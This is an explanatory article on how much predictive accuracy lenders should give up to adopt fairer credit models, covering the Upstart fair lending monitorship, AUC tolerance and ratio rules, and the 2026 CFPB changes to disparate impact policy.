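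Two participants thought the strict firms were inconsistent. Every model gets less accurate as applicants and the economy change, and a firm may let accuracy fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining the model. They asked why firms accept that loss as a model ages but not when it comes from adopting a fairer model.

The choice of rule decides the example. This table treats each percentage as a share of the current model's AUC:

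| Rule | Lowest acceptable AUC | Candidate at 0.857 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No loss | 0.8600 | Rejected |
| Loss of up to 1% | 0.8514 | Accepted |
| Loss of up to 2% | 0.8428 | Accepted |
| Same 2.5% tolerance as for aging | 0.8385 | Accepted |
| Same 5% tolerance as for aging | 0.8170 | Accepted |

The comparison with aging is a good argument against a zero-loss rule, but it isn't conclusive. A bank puts up with aging because retraining costs money, and the candidate will age too. With a floor of 0.8385, the current model can lose 0.0215 before the bank has to retrain it, and the candidate can lose 0.0185. If both decline at the same steady rate and the current model would last 24 months, the candidate would last about 21. Retraining three months early costs money, though probably not much.

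A percentage loss of AUC is also larger than it sounds. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so the current model's AUC is only 0.36 better than guessing, and a 2.5% loss of AUC removes 6% of that advantage. A model no better than chance has a KS of zero, so a 5% loss of KS is not equivalent to a 5% loss of AUC. The firms interviewed used different measures (AUC, KS, plain accuracy and forecast dollar losses), so their tolerances are hard to compare.

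### What a small loss can cost borrowers and the bank

An AUC that is 0.003 lower means that, out of every 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one person who repaid, the model puts about three more in the wrong order. A difference this small can still cost a bank money. If the bank makes 100,000 loans and the default rate rises from 3.0% to 3.1%, another 100 people default. At $5,000 a loan, the bank loses another $500,000, minus whatever it earns from good customers whom the old model would have rejected.

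The bank can't tell from the AUC whether this will happen, because the AUC averages over all possible cut-offs and the bank uses only one. The three extra mistakes cost the bank nothing if they are all among people whom both models would reject, but they could cost more than the bank would expect from the AUC if they are among people near the cut-off.

The extra defaults may also fall on the people the bank meant to help. FinRegLab reported in 2023 that many people in the field accept, partly for this reason, that lenders needn't adopt a meaningfully less accurate model. The experiment by Blattner and colleagues gives the worry some support, since one of the fairer models mistakenly rejected fewer minority applicants but mistakenly approved more.

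However, a zero-loss rule doesn't prevent this, because a candidate with the same AUC as the current model could still predict less well for Black applicants and better for everyone else. A bank worried about harmful loans should estimate defaults and mistaken rejections for each group at the cut-off it plans to use. It will have to guess whether rejected applicants would have repaid, but it has to do that for the current model too.

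### An outside search at Upstart

The most detailed public account of such a decision concerns Upstart, an online platform whose machine-learning model helps banks approve and price personal loans. The model uses applicants' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that people who had attended colleges serving mainly minority students paid more than similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. In December 2020 the company signed an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, that made the law firm Relman Colfax a "neutral, independent" monitor of the platform (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). The firm worked with two companies, Sentrana and BLDS. BLDS is now among the plaintiffs challenging the CFPB's 2026 rule.

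Upstart supplied the data, including the race and sex labels it used in its own tests. In its second report, from November 2021, Relman Colfax explained that the demographic labels were mostly estimates. The race labels came from BISG with the weighting method, the sex labels came from first names, and only age came from the applicants. Upstart also provided borrower records and a program that converted the model's predictions into interest rates. This let the monitor train alternative models and see how they would affect loan offers, which few fair lending teams can do when they are separated from model developers.

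The monitor looked for alternatives only if a disparity was statistically significant and also passed one of two thresholds:

- For approvals, the threshold was an AIR below 0.90.
- For interest rates, it was a standardized mean difference (the gap in average rates relative to their spread) above 0.30.

Relman Colfax said that many lenders use these thresholds internally. It preferred 0.90 to the 0.80 used in employment law, partly because a lender can validate and adjust an automated model fairly easily. The weighting method also tends to understate disparities, which is another reason for a strict threshold.

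In the third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the monitor found that approvals of Black applicants fell below the 0.90 threshold. Some groups also paid higher rates, but the differences did not exceed the 0.30 threshold. The monitor found no good evidence that individual inputs acted as proxies for race, sex or age, although its method couldn't detect proxies that might arise from combinations of inputs.

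It then tried many combinations of inputs and training settings and measured the disparities of each resulting model. Most candidates were too inaccurate or no fairer. The monitor measured accuracy with Upstart's own error score, which covers both defaults and early repayment, and concentrated on two candidates:

| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
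| Approval disparities | Smaller for Black and Hispanic applicants | AIR of at least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Loan offers accepted | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

Upstart earns a fee when an applicant accepts a loan, so either model would have directly increased its revenue. The lenders and investors who fund the loans would have borne the expected loss, and they might then have taken their money elsewhere. But the profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model predicts perfectly, which makes any model with different predictions look worse. The monitor's tests suggested that the existing model overestimated defaults.

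The monitor also checked whether the new models would approve people who couldn't repay. Model 2 was as good as Upstart's model at identifying defaulters. Model 4 missed more of them, but it flagged fewer people who went on to repay.

Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart replaced the model under study before the monitor finished. The monitor instead recommended that Upstart use the monitor's methods on future models. Confidentiality safeguards had made the work much slower than an internal test. A bank's own fair lending team wouldn't need all of those safeguards, but developers could still update a model before the team finishes searching for alternatives.

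### The disagreement over accuracy

Upstart and the monitor never agreed on how much less accurate a fairer model could acceptably be. The monitor reasoned that a company launching a model can't know exactly how accurate it will be on new borrowers, so the company already accepts a range of likely results. In the monitor's view, it should also accept a fairer model whose expected result is within that range. For Upstart's model, the range was plus or minus 10 points on the error score, which included Model 2 but not Model 4.

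Upstart compared the two models directly on the same test data. Suppose the existing model has errors of 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 on five sets of borrowers, and an alternative has errors of 485, 495, 505, 515 and 525. The alternative is worse by 5 every time, so Upstart would conclude that it is less accurate. The monitor would accept the alternative because its average error of 505 is within one standard error (about 7) of the existing model's average of 500.

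Both calculations are correct. Upstart's is the better way to find out whether one model is less accurate than another, but the monitor wanted to know whether the difference would matter in practice. It had some evidence that small differences don't matter. In one experiment, an alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. But the experiment used a simplified model, and the monitor had used some of the later data to choose the alternative's inputs.

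The monitor's rule is awkward because the acceptable loss depends on the amount of test data. With 15 test sets instead of five, the range for Upstart shrank to about 5 points, and Model 2 would have passed by only 0.2. The bank's candidate, with an AUC of 0.857, has the same problem. If the bank tests on 10,000 borrowers, 500 of whom defaulted, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.011, and the loss of 0.003 is well within it. With a million borrowers and the same default rate, the standard error is about 0.001, and the candidate fails. A large bank could therefore reject a model that a small one would have to accept, even though both would lose the same accuracy.

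But a rule that rejects a fairer model for any detectable loss in performance is worse. Developers have already tuned the existing model to do well on the chosen performance measure, so a fairer one will usually score at least slightly lower, and with enough data a bank can detect even a trivial difference. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Relman Colfax's fourth and final report as monitor, warned that an elaborate testing program could become "window-dressing" if the lender rarely or never adopted the fairer models it found.

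By then Upstart had accepted nearly all the other recommendations. It tested for disparities before every model update, used the 0.90 threshold, and checked that an alternative didn't create new disparities for another group. It refused the accuracy standard, saying its business depends on making the most accurate predictions possible for the investors who fund its loans. The monitor didn't verify Upstart's claim that its own stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially.

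Upstart and the monitor also disagreed over search methods. Upstart said it had developed a form of adversarial debiasing, but because of the operating costs, it planned to use this method to reduce approval disparities only when the AIR was below 0.80. Between 0.80 and 0.90, it would normally use a more traditional search. The monitor thought Upstart should use adversarial debiasing, the better method, whenever the AIR was below 0.90.

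Relman Colfax, the monitor, acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart on accuracy. Under federal commentary at the time, the test was whether a lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" in a less discriminatory way. Some courts have required an alternative to be "equally effective", while the housing department's 2013 rule required only that it could serve the lender's interests. The monitor knew of no decision in a comparable case. The closest precedents were from employment law, where courts have let employers treat nearly equal test scores as ties because the differences were too small to mean anything.

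### Proposed rules for adoption

Some people in the industry want to judge a fairer model's loss of predictive performance by the tolerance the bank already uses when it validates or monitors models. If the bank treats a certain loss as unimportant there, it would have to accept the same loss in a fairer model. Relman Colfax reported that some lenders already do something like this, for example with a limit of 5% of KS. The rule suits each firm's circumstances, but if the bank's tolerance is small, the rule allows only a small loss. FinRegLab gives the example of a variation of 0.01% of AUC, which would rule out the candidate at 0.857. A bank could tighten its tolerance to avoid adopting fairer models, but it would then have to retrain its models more often.

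NCRC proposed a ratio instead. As FinRegLab describes it, a lender would divide an alternative's gain in fairness by its loss of accuracy, and would have to adopt the alternative if the result was 2.0 or more. The candidate gains 5 points of AIR and loses 0.3 points of AUC, so its ratio is 5 / 0.3, or about 17. (If the lender measured the gain as a percentage of the distance from an AIR of 1, the ratio would be about 64, so the rule would need to specify the measure.)

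The two approaches can disagree about larger changes. The automated methods that Blattner and colleagues tested typically gained 10 points of AIR for 2.5 points of AUC. Applied to the bank's current model, that would give an AUC of 0.835 and an AIR of 0.84:

| Rule | AUC 0.857, AIR 0.79 | AUC 0.835, AIR 0.84 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No loss | Reject | Reject |
| Loss of up to 2% | Adopt | Reject |
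| Same 2.5% tolerance as for aging | Adopt | Reject |
| Ratio of at least 2.0 | Adopt (ratio 17) | Adopt (ratio 4) |

Unlike a fixed tolerance, NCRC's ratio accounts for how much fairness a bank gains for the accuracy it loses. But the ratio doesn't limit the total loss. A model that gave up 10 points of AUC for 20 points of AIR would pass, though few banks could accept that loss. Critics also told FinRegLab that one number for the whole market wouldn't suit lenders with different customers. A bank could combine the two rules by setting a maximum accuracy loss and using the ratio to compare the models that stay within it.

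Other proposals would have had the CFPB search for alternatives itself. It would either do so during examinations and publish its methods, or screen lenders' models on its own large data set and search for alternatives to the riskiest ones. This would take the search away from banks that might prefer to find nothing. FinRegLab doubted that the agency had enough staff, or that it could use one data set to find alternatives to models trained on quite different data. The Upstart case adds to those doubts because a well-equipped monitor with the company's cooperation still finished too late to replace the model it had studied.

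### What the 2026 changes leave in place

The CFPB can no longer realistically be expected to search for fairer models, because it now says the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover disparate impact. It had never formally set out a duty to search. Consumer Reports and Consumer Federation of America (2024) asked it to put in writing what its staff had said aloud several times, but the 2026 rule did the opposite.

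NCRC's proposal relied on the CFPB to make the ratio compulsory, so a federal requirement also has little chance for now. NCRC (2025) objected to the plan to remove disparate impact from the rules. A bank can still calculate the ratio voluntarily, and a state could require it under its own law.

The validation tolerance has held up best because it doesn't depend on a regulator setting a number. It remains useful wherever disparate impact law still applies. Even if a court overturned the CFPB's rule, banks would still have no official figure for acceptable loss.

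Even where the law hasn't changed, executives now have less reason to adopt a fairer model. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that the bank looked for alternatives more "to avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam" than out of fear of lawsuits, and the OCC has since deferred its upcoming exams. Private agreements like Upstart's don't depend on federal examiners, but the company must be willing to open its model to outsiders.

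The CFPB's comment on criteria designed to advantage a group makes a special exception for fairness look riskier. A bank that still wants to adopt fairer models therefore has a new reason to decide in advance how much loss of AUC it will accept, and to apply that limit consistently. If it already accepts a 1% loss to make a model cheaper to run or easier to explain, it can accept the same loss for a fairer model and point out that it gave that model no special treatment.
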